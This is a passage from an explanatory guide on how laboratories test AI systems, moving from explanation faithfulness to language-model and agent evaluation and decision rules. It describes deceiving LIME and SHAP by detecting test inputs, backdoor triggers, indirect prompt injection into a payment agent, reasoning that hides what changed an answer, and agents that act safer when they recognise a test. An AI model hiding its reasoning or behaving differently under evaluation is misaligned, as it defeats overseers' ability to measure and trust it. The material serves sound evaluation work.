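Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite order even when the replacement value is not in dispute. Suppose the bank may give the loan applicant only one reason. Sufficiency is the drop in the risk score when the tester keeps only the stated reason, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the tester removes only that reason, and a large drop is good.

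| Stated reason | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed card payment | 0.4 | 0 |
| Short time in job | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The missed payment scores better on sufficiency, and the short time in the job scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can conflict in this way. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, not that one of the measures must be wrong. In their view, the tester has to complete the requirement by considering what the explanation is for.

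One example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons. If the notice is meant to help applicants get a loan next time, comprehensiveness seems the better choice for the bank, because an applicant who fixed only a missed card payment would be refused again.

Measures seem to conflict more often on some data and networks than on others. Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods with 17 measures on networks that process documents. Several faithfulness measures agreed moderately to strongly, but the infidelity and monotonicity measures gave unreliable results. Occlusion was the most faithful method overall, which is partly to be expected because occlusion and many faithfulness tests both work by removing features.

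*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests explanations by building a simple predictor from them and running it on new data. It ranked four explanation methods in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. On average, its rankings correlated at 0.45 with those from an established faithfulness measure and at 0.43 with those from the infidelity measure. At that level of agreement, the top-ranked method depends on the choice of measure in many cases.

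Other studies report worse results. LATEC, a 2024 benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 measures, found that conflicts between measures made the rankings unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best method on one measure was often the worst on another. It recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree, which an average would hide.

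### Stability, randomisation and known answers

#### Stability

Two almost identical X-rays with the same output should normally have similar heat maps. To test this, the laboratory makes many small changes to an image and records the largest change in the explanation:

instability = largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all tested x′ close to x

Here E(x) is the list of feature scores for image x. The laboratory should also run the method several times on exactly the same image, because LIME and many versions of SHAP use random samples.

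A stable explanation can still be useless. A program that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable, whatever the network does. Instability is also not always a fault, because a faithful explanation has to change when the network reacts strongly to a small change in the input.

#### Randomisation

The program that always highlights the centre would fail a randomisation check. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculates the heat map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heat map should change greatly. In a second version, the tester trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its heat maps with those of the normal network.

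Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps, passed the check. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the higher layers of the network were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any information about the classes. Such maps are dangerous because a crisp outline of a lung suggests that the network has found the lung, even if its weights are random.

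A laboratory can use the check to reject a method but not to approve one. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong region.

#### Known answers

The laboratory can also create a network for which it knows the right explanation. For example, it might add a small white marker to every pneumonia image in a training set, but to none of the healthy ones, and train a network on the set. If adding the marker to a healthy image changes the output to "pneumonia", and removing it from a pneumonia image changes the output to "healthy", the network relies on the marker, and a faithful heat map has to highlight it. The laboratory can use networks it has poisoned for a backdoor test in the same way, because the trigger is the known explanation.

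*XAI-Units* turns this idea into a collection of small tests, like those programmers use for individual pieces of code. A planted rule is usually simpler than what a network learns from real data, so a method that finds a white marker may still miss a faint combination of texture and shape. But if it can't even find the marker, the laboratory has little reason to trust it on the customer's network.

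### Do explanations help people?

Unlike these tests, a user trial involves the people who will use the explanations. The laboratory randomly divides typical users into groups. For example, one group of doctors might see only the X-ray, a second might also see the network's output, and a third might see the X-ray, the output and a heat map. Some of the outputs have to be wrong, because otherwise a heat map that made doctors accept every output would get the best result.

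Jabbour and colleagues ran a similar trial with 457 clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians judged whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some cases with output from a normal model and others with output from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, favour pneumonia in older patients. Only some of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the AI changed this:

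| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Normal model, output only | +2.9 |
| Normal model, output and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, output only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, output and heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have helped slightly with the normal model, but they did not protect clinicians from the biased one. The difference between −11.3 and −9.1 was not statistically significant, even though the biased model's heat maps often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

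In other trials, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct (Bansal et al., *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). A laboratory should therefore report users' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect outputs. Asking doctors whether they liked the heat map or felt they understood the network does not measure their accuracy in either case.

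### Manipulated explanations

A developer who expects an assessment may have a reason to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed how to do it. LIME and the version of SHAP they attacked learn about a model by running it on artificial variations of a real case. Many of these variations look odd, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Slack and colleagues built a model in three parts:

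1. A detector that distinguishes real cases from artificial variations.
2. A biased rule that the model applies to real cases, for example one based only on race.
3. A harmless rule that the model applies to artificial variations, based on a feature unrelated to race.

A model can be built to make biased decisions about real people but apply a harmless rule to most of the inputs that LIME and SHAP use to test it. Both methods then report the feature used in the harmless rule as the main reason for the model's decisions. One of the datasets used to test this deception came from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. The deception worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP.

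A deletion test might not catch this, because it also creates unnatural inputs. The detector would recognise them and switch to the harmless rule, so the test could confirm the false explanation. A laboratory is more likely to catch it by comparing decisions for realistic pairs of people who differ only in race. With access to the code, the laboratory can also look for a component that checks whether an input is real. Pachl, Langer and colleagues discuss the security of explanation methods more generally in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, and two of these researchers work for the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik.

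#### Drift under attack

Attackers from outside can also disturb explanations. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, attacked two networks, one that detects phishing websites and one that detects intrusions in network traffic. For each feature, they measured how far its SHAP score moved:

drift of a feature = average of |SHAP score after the attack − SHAP score before it|

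Rajhans and Khawarey calculated this on 256 test cases per dataset. In the phishing network, the scores of features about redirects and linked files drifted most. They conclude that robustness and explanations fail together, because the features with the largest drift were mostly the ones the network's loss was most sensitive to.

The conclusion is plausible, but drift alone doesn't show that an explanation has failed. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the network's output and a fixed reference value. If an attack lowers the phishing score from 0.9 to 0.2, the sum of the SHAP scores must fall by 0.7, and an explanation that stayed the same would be false. The laboratory should therefore measure drift separately for attacks that leave the output nearly unchanged. It can search for such attacks with PGD by rewarding changes in the explanation and penalising changes in the output.

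The study's PGD attack was also poorly tuned. At the highest strength, the fast gradient sign method cut the phishing network's accuracy from 91% to 30%, but PGD, normally the stronger attack, cut it only to about 72%. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the way PGD's projection interacts with the scaled features. A simpler explanation is that they ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its starting point, while the limit was 0.3. A properly tuned PGD attack might have caused more drift.

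### Test criteria for medical AI in Germany

The German Federal Office for Information Security has tried to include explainability in a practical test scheme. In Project 540, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute developed test criteria for networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms. The Office's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnostic and Prognosis Systems* describes the project as a feasibility study and notes that no testing tools were in general use. The institute revised the requirements after feedback from medical staff and technical experts.

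Ma and colleagues, who work at the institute, list the four criteria:

| Criterion | How the tester examines it |
|---|---|
| Performance | Measure how well the network does on unaltered data |
| Robustness | Measure the same thing on disturbed data |
| Uncertainty | Run the network several times with random variations and measure the spread of its outputs |
| Explainability | Explain the network's predictions with a suitable method, such as TCAV |

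TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". It checks whether a network uses a concept that people understand, such as the irregular border that doctors look for in a melanoma. The tester collects images with and without irregular borders, records the network's internal activations and finds the direction that separates the two groups. Then the tester calculates:

TCAV score = share of melanoma images for which a small step in that direction raises the melanoma score

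A score near 1 suggests that irregular borders count towards a diagnosis of melanoma. To check that the score isn't due to chance, the tester repeats the calculation with random groups of images. Even if borders score highly, the network may also use the measuring scale, so the tester has to include unwanted concepts as well.

In the scheme, a network earns points for each measurement that reaches a reference value, and experts can give some criteria more weight than others. This works well for accuracy but is harder for explainability, because the scheme needs a number and a threshold, and under the listed criterion the tester has to explain predictions but not check whether the explanations are faithful. A laboratory that adopts the scheme should add this check and decide whether to let high accuracy make up for poor explainability, as it can when points are simply added.

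### Can an explanation count as evidence?

The German Federal Office for Information Security's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that post-hoc methods help researchers make discoveries and developers improve models, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures questionable. The two uses differ partly because developers looking for faults in their own network want an accurate explanation, whereas developers facing an assessment may only want a convincing one.

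In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be the same as the model. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and users can't tell which. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Her best-known example uses three rules to predict rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS. Hamon and colleagues similarly recommended explainability by design where an AI system could harm people's fundamental rights.

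Her argument is strong for decisions like the bank's, which use a few meaningful features. A laboratory can ask the developer to train a small, readable model on the same data. If this model makes almost as few errors as the network, the bank has little reason to prefer the network.

It is weaker for X-rays, where the inputs are hundreds of thousands of pixels and a short list of rules is unlikely to work. Readable models don't automatically lead to better decisions either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help, and some could see exactly how it calculated its prediction. These people were better at predicting the output of a simple model. But they were worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too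 much information to deal with.

A post-hoc explanation is most useful to a laboratory when it points to a fault, because the laboratory can check for the fault without relying on the explanation. If a heat map highlights the marker in the corner of an X-ray, the tester can cover the marker in 500 X-rays and count how many diagnoses change. The result is evidence about the network even if the heat map was unreliable. A heat map that highlights only the lungs doesn't give the tester a specific fault to check. The laboratory should still cover the marker, and anything else in the image that has no medical meaning, before it reports that the network relies on the lungs.

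## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

Suppose the bank from the previous section also builds an assistant on a language model, a network that produces text piece by piece. The first version answers customers' questions. A later version is an agent, meaning the model can use tools, in this case to read a customer's messages and make payments. The bank still wants to know whether the assistant copes with changed inputs, resists attack and explains its answers accurately, but the tests designed for the speed-limit camera don't suit this system.

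The camera picks from a short list of speed limits, and each sign has one right answer. Customers can type anything, and a question about overdraft fees has many acceptable answers, so the laboratory can't simply compare the output with a label. Text also has no equivalent of a limit of 8 colour steps, because adding the word "not" can reverse a question, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave its meaning unchanged. An agent's final message may look harmless even though the agent has already paid the wrong person, so the tester has to check every action as well as the reply.

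The output can also change when the input doesn't. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests. The same model may also have noticeably different abilities when run by different providers, and a provider can change its settings without telling the bank. The laboratory can ask the same set of questions at the start and end of the test. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the system probably changed during the test.

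### Repeating and rewording the question

A laboratory measures a language model's robustness by asking it each question several times and in several versions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout, and may have different answers.

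They put every question to 18 models six times. If a model gets c of its six answers right, then:

accuracy on a single try = c ÷ 6

chance that four tries are all right = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

The family score multiplies the second number across the four questions, so it estimates how often all 16 answers would be right. Suppose a model always answers three questions correctly and answers the fourth correctly five times out of six. Its accuracy on single tries is 23/24, or 95.8%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

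These are the five best models and two others:

| Model | Single tries | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models average 86% when all 16 answers must be right. Some of the drop is expected, because a model has more chances to fail in 16 answers than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does better because it tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the lost family score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. The bank can correct occasional errors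 by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this won't correct errors that a model makes every time.

Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, so a laboratory can't test one version of a question and assume the rest will give the same result. Results also depend on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 63.1% to 80.5% when it used more computation to reason before answering.

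The scores do not measure how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, but this does not show that people are more consistent than the models, because no one answered the same question twice.

For the bank, the laboratory could write four versions of each of several hundred real customer questions. When it calculates confidence limits, it should count each family of four versions as one sample, just as it would count ten video frames of one sign as one sign.

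### Can another model mark the answers?

The test by Kelly and colleagues produced 58,752 answers, too many for people to mark, so they used another language model as a judge. It received the question, the answer and the correct solution or a marking scheme, and returned yes or no. A second model checked the answers the judge had marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly right. That check could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted, and such errors would make the tested models look better than they are.

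Judge models do much worse when they assess an agent's actions. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), members of the international network tested two agents in nine languages. Two judge models and human annotators decided whether each agent had acted safely. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. If an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators counted a failure, but some judges passed the agent because it had not finished the task.

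People's labels aren't perfect either. Annotators in the exercise sometimes reached different verdicts on the same actions. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same case again. As with photographs of road signs, the laboratory should have two people label each answer and a third settle disagreements.

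The network's guidance recommends checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a way to correct the judge's errors. The basic version is:

corrected rate = judge's acceptance rate on all the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled ones

People and the judge both label an acceptable answer 1 and an unacceptable one 0. Suppose the judge accepts 92% of 2,000 answers from the bank's assistant. People and the judge then both label another 200 answers, chosen at random. The judge accepts ten that people reject and rejects two that people accept. The correction is (2 − 10)/200, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 88%.

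A rough 95% interval for this figure is 84.4% to 91.6%. With only the 200 human labels, it would be about 83.5% to 92.5%, so the judge has made the estimate slightly more precise. This benefit shrinks as people and the judge disagree more often, and when they disagree on about a quarter of the answers, the human labels alone are usually about as good. At the disagreement rates in the agent exercise, a judge may therefore save the laboratory very little work.

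The laboratory needs human labels even if it compares two judges, because both may make the same mistake. It also has to check the judge against human labels again for each new product, since a judge that is reliable on questions about fees may be poor at spotting a suspicious payment.

### Red teaming and prompt injection

Much of the security testing of language models is red teaming, in which testers try to make the system break its rules, adapting their approach as they learn. They might try to get the bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance. NIST distinguishes this from model testing, which uses prompts fixed in advance. Red teaming is good at finding failures, but the share of attempts that succeed is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the testers pursue whatever seems to work.

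Prompt injection is an attack in which text overrides the developer's instructions to the system. In a direct injection, the user types the text. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming message. The bank's agent is exposed to indirect injection because anyone can send a customer a message.

To test this, the laboratory sets up a copy of the bank's system with invented accounts and asks the agent to do ordinary jobs, such as paying a bill that has arrived by message. Some of the messages also contain an instruction to send money to the tester. The laboratory then calculates:

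attack success rate = runs in which the agent follows the injected instruction ÷ all runs with an injection

usefulness = runs in which the agent completes the customer's task correctly ÷ all runs

It needs both numbers because an agent that never pays anyone has an attack success rate of zero. It should also measure usefulness with and without injections, as in this invented result:

| Version of the agent | Attack success | Usefulness without injections | Usefulness with injections |
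|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12% | 94% | 85% |
| Strict filter | 1% | 70% | 52% |

The filter stops most attacks, but customers now have to pay nearly a third of their bills themselves. The 1% of attacks that get through still matter because an attacker can send many messages.

The agent exercise combined security and usefulness in one score. In its injection tasks, an agent failed if it followed the injected instruction even partly, or if it refused the user's harmless task. Averaged across the languages, one agent passed about 46% of all tasks and the other about 23%. Those figures also include tasks in which the user asked for something harmful and tasks with unclear instructions, so you cannot calculate an attack success rate from them.

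Some passes didn't show that the agent had resisted the attack. Agents sometimes copied an injected instruction along with the rest of a web page, as ordinary text, so Seah and colleagues suggest designing more realistic injections. Agents also failed on about 30% of harmless tasks in English for technical reasons. A more capable agent might have carried out attacks that these two agents could not complete. The exercise dates from 2025, so its pass rates are a poor guide to current agents, but a laboratory can still make the same scoring mistakes.

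Public collections of injection attacks are a good place to start. But a developer can tune a filter to stop exactly those attacks, so the laboratory should also write new ones for the product, just as it adapts attacks to an image classifier's defences.

An agent can leak data even when nobody attacks it. In one task, the user asked the agent to publish a series of posts from a file, and one of the posts contained a password. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, later ran a joint test for such leaks in routine use. The laboratory testing the bank's agent should include tasks like this and count a leak as a failure even without an attacker.

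### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, and many models produce long reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out what actually changed the answer, even though it looks like a better explanation than a heat map.

A laboratory can test this with a planted cue, much as it can plant a white marker in X-rays to test a heat map. It asks a set of multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with an added remark, for example that a bank manager thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the manager:

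disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

Because answers vary between runs, the laboratory also has to count how often the model switches to B without the remark. Suppose it switches on 200 of 1,000 questions with the remark and on 20 without it. The remark probably caused about 180 of the switches. If the reasoning mentions the manager in 60 of the 200 cases, the disclosure rate is 30%, or about 33% (60 of 180) after subtracting the random switches.

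Turpin and colleagues used a similar design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested models that reason at length before answering and found that their written reasoning also often left out hints that had changed their answers. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the laboratory has to run the test on the version the bank uses.

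A high disclosure rate would still apply only to the cues the tester thought of. The laboratory can also change a step in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same however badly the tester damages the reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

The mismatch is sometimes visible without a planted cue. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the written steps reached the right result, but the model gave a different final answer. The agent exercise checked for such contradictions with a measure called logical consistency, which at least 84% of outputs passed. But this measure doesn't test faithfulness, because reasoning can agree with the answer B even if it never mentions the manager.

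### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. In the English part of the agent exercise, annotators noticed cases where an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation, at least two for one agent and five for the other. In one case, the agent had to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It did so, described the task as an exercise, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

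In that case the signs of a test may have made the agent more willing to do something harmful, so the test could overstate the danger. The opposite effect is more worrying for a customer. Suppose the bank's agent recognises half of the tests and acts safely in 99% of those, but in only 80% of the others. The laboratory measures 89.5%, but the agent acts safely in only 80% of requests from real customers, which contain no signs of a test. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the measurement but would not correct the overestimate.

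The laboratory can remove some of the signs of a test. One such sign in the agent exercise was that an imitation of the software site GitHub did not accept the usual search commands. The laboratory can also run the same tasks with and without an obvious sign of a test to see whether the behaviour changes, and it can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about testing. The network's guidance advises evaluators to report any such remarks and their likely effect on the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and that measuring this is still a research problem. A laboratory therefore cannot correct for test recognition as it can for a judge's errors.

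### Why did different institutes get different results?

The international network has run three joint exercises, mainly to improve testing methods. In the first, in October and November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

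On school mathematics problems, Singapore measured a score of 89.9% for the model and the United States measured 96.4%. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found that the gap came from the programs that extracted the final number from the text and from different limits on answer length. Correcting the test software raised Singapore's score to 96.2% without any change to the model.

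Three teams tested the model on a reading test and got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100. None of them had made a mistake, but their prompts differed. The American team had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two had given basic instructions. Each result is valid for its own prompt, so a score means little unless the prompt is reported with it.

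According to the network's later guidance, evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know the best it can do. They must then tune the prompt on different questions from those they use for the final score. The guidance calls ignoring this rule one of the most common and serious mistakes.

The exercise that Vij and colleagues describe covered ten languages and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Translation may explain some of the difference. For example, English names left in a translated prompt produce a mixture of languages that few users would type. Native speakers therefore have to adapt the prompts rather than translate them literally.

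The third exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which two agents had ten attempts each at puzzles that required breaking into computer systems. On a set of 79 puzzles, one agent solved 49% in some attempts but not in others, and the other did so for 57%. A single attempt would have been weak evidence of whether an agent could solve such a puzzle. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

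Other results could easily have misled the testers:

- One agent used up its allowance of text in about 81% of its failures on the harder puzzles. Doubling the allowance hardly helped, so the limit was not the real cause.
- Higher temperatures lowered one agent's score but not the other's, probably because the second agent had other settings that limited randomness.
- One puzzle named a file that did not exist under that name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one agent's failures and 13% of the other's, although not every fault was decisive.

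Nobody could have found these causes from the average score, so the laboratory has to keep complete records of what the agent did and read many of them, especially the failures. The network's 2026 guidance covers this in detail but excludes red teaming and most problems specific to agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

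### Singapore's Starter Kit and the draft standard

The most practical guidance for a product such as the bank's assistant is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Version 1.0 covers five risks: wrong or invented information, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and attacks through prompts.

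The laboratory first tests the complete application, as a customer would use it. If the results are poor, it tests the components to find out why. Suppose the bank's assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee. The search component may have found an outdated document, or the model may have misread the right one. Each fault would need a different repair. For undesirable content and data leaks, the kit also includes tests of whether an application has become too cautious to be helpful.

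The kit leaves each organisation to choose its own pass thresholds, because a medical application needs higher accuracy than a general enquiry service. It recommends some public benchmarks, but none for bias or data leaks, since these depend too much on the application. Two laboratories could therefore follow the kit and still test the same assistant with different questions and thresholds.

The kit draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using language-model applications with 16 testing firms in early 2025. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reported the lessons but did not ask for the test results, so the pilot does not show how many applications performed well. Only five tests used standard benchmarks. Most testing firms had to create test data for the application because hardly any customer had suitable data ready. The foundation also found that human experts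 were essential at every stage.

Resaro tested the robustness of an assistant for investigating money laundering by introducing missing values and wrong numbers into 100 typical queries. To check robustness, the testers of a bank's email generator gave it the same input several times and calculated how similar the drafts were. This is a simple way to find unstable outputs, but two emails can be almost identical and still quote different interest rates. The testers therefore also measured how often the emails contained invented or contradictory statements.

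The pilot has since become a permanent programme, which had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026).

Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make tests of generative AI easier to reproduce and compare (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, April 2026). The planned technical specification will contain requirements and guidance on benchmarks, red teaming, the analysis of results and documentation. It builds on ISO/IEC 42119-7, also unfinished, which covers red teaming for all types of AI.

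ISO lists part 8 as in early development, so a laboratory cannot yet test against a final version. The part's title also limits it to systems that take text and return text. That scope fits the first version of the bank's assistant, but for the agent that makes payments, the laboratory would still need its own method for checking what the agent does with the money.

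## How does a measurement become a pass or a fail, and would another laboratory agree?

In the speed-limit test, the network misread 14 of 2,000 signs in fog. The measured error rate of 0.7% is below the company's 1% limit, but the upper 95% confidence bound is about 1.1%. Whether the camera passes therefore depends on the decision rule, which specifies how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty in its verdict.

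Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory has to agree on this rule with the customer, unless the standard it tests against already contains one. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies, adds that they should agree before the measurements begin. Otherwise the customer could wait for the result and then ask for a rule under which it passes.

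### Three rules for the same 14 errors

Simple acceptance compares the measured value directly with the limit. A network with up to 20 errors on 2,000 signs passes.

Under guarded acceptance, the laboratory uses a stricter limit for the measured value. The difference is the guard band:

guard band = limit in the requirement − limit for the measured value

A wider guard band makes it less likely that a network passes without meeting the requirement. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the laboratory can allow at most 12 errors, an error rate of 0.6%, so the guard band is 0.4 percentage points.

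Guarded rejection moves the limit the other way, so that a network fails only if the evidence against it is strong. In an example from a 2012 guide published by OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, police measure speed with a radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the radar shows about 107 km/h or more.

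The three rules have very different consequences for the camera:

| Rule | Errors allowed on 2,000 signs | Verdict on 14 errors | Chance of failing a network with a true error rate of 0.7% | Chance of passing a network with a true error rate of 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 12 | Fail | 64% | 0.2% |
| Simple acceptance | 20 | Pass | 5% | 14% |
| Guarded rejection | 28 | Pass | Less than 0.1% | 70% |

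ILAC also describes a rule with four verdicts. With the same margins, up to 12 errors would be a pass, 13 to 20 a conditional pass, 21 to 28 a conditional fail, and more than 28 a fail. The camera would get a conditional pass, which is more informative than a plain pass or fail, provided the company keeps the word "conditional" in its brochure.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, publishes simple acceptance as a decision rule and warns that the risk of a wrong verdict can reach 50% near the limit. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) states that simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own. According to the OIML guide, users of this rule normally also limit the measurement uncertainty. Without such a limit, a laboratory could test just 100 photographs. A network with a true error rate of 3% would then make at most one error, and pass,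 about 19% of the time.

The laboratory can also plan for an unclear result by testing in two stages, which ISO 10576 allows, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods*. For the camera, it could test 2,000 signs, then another 2,000 if the first result is unclear. This gives a poor network two chances to pass, so both limits have to be stricter than for a single test. One safe choice is to allow at most 11 errors on the first 2,000 signs, or 27 on all 4,000. A network with 28 errors on 4,000 signs would then fail, although it would pass if the laboratory had planned a single test of that size.

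### Who bears the risk of a wrong verdict?

In the OIML guide, the consumer's risk is the chance of passing a product that doesn't meet the requirement, and the producer's risk is the chance of failing one that does. A guard band lowers one of these risks and raises the other, but testing more photographs can lower both.

ILAC holds that the recipient of a verdict takes the risk, because the recipient specifies the rule. This makes sense for a factory that sends in its own thermometer for calibration and loses money if the thermometer is wrong. The camera company also chooses the rule, but drivers and pedestrians bear much of the harm if a poor network passes. The company therefore has a reason to choose simple acceptance even where a guard band would be safer. A regulator, or a carmaker that buys the camera, can prevent that choice by prescribing the rule.

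A good network can fail under guarded acceptance. A network with a true error rate of 0.7% in all four weather conditions has a 36% chance of passing in each, and less than a 2% chance of passing in all four. The laboratory would need about 8,000 photographs per condition to raise the chance of passing in each to 90%.

These calculations cover only the uncertainty from choosing a sample of photographs. The British Standards Institution's *Statistical methods* uses "uncertainty" to cover all sources of variation in a result, which for the camera include wrong labels and errors in measuring the density of the fog. If two of the 14 errors turn out to be mistakes in the labels, the network has made 12 errors and passes under guarded acceptance. The laboratory should therefore check the labels of all the photographs before it gives a verdict, because rechecking only the apparent errors can lower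 the error count but cannot raise it.

### Where does the limit come from?

Some limits come from the law, and others from technical standards or industry schemes. In another of the OIML guide's examples, a regulation allows at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of industrial waste water.

A laboratory can also derive a limit from human performance by showing the same photographs to drivers. If they misread 1.5% of the signs, a limit of 1% requires the camera to do better than people. The drivers' error rate depends on who takes part and how long they may look, and it has its own uncertainty. Comparing the camera with the previous model is easier, because the laboratory can run both on the same photographs and count the signs that only one of them misreads. But the new camera may be better than the old one and still misread too many signs.

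The pass limit for the speed-limit camera is the company's own claim. Such a claim is easy to test, but the company may have chosen a limit it already knew it could meet. A risk calculation gives an independent reason for a limit. If a car passes 200 signs in fog each year, a camera with an error rate of 1% misreads two of them. That may be acceptable if the camera only shows the speed limit to the driver. If a million such cars set their own speed from the reading, the same error rate causes two million wrong speed settings a year, unless a map or another sensor corrects them.

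#### The AI Act's "appropriate level"

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for setting general objectives without metrics or thresholds. A laboratory that measures an error rate of 0.7% in fog can't tell from Article 15 whether that is low enough. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to work with others on ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, and a passage quoted by Schaeffter (2024) names metrology organisations among them.

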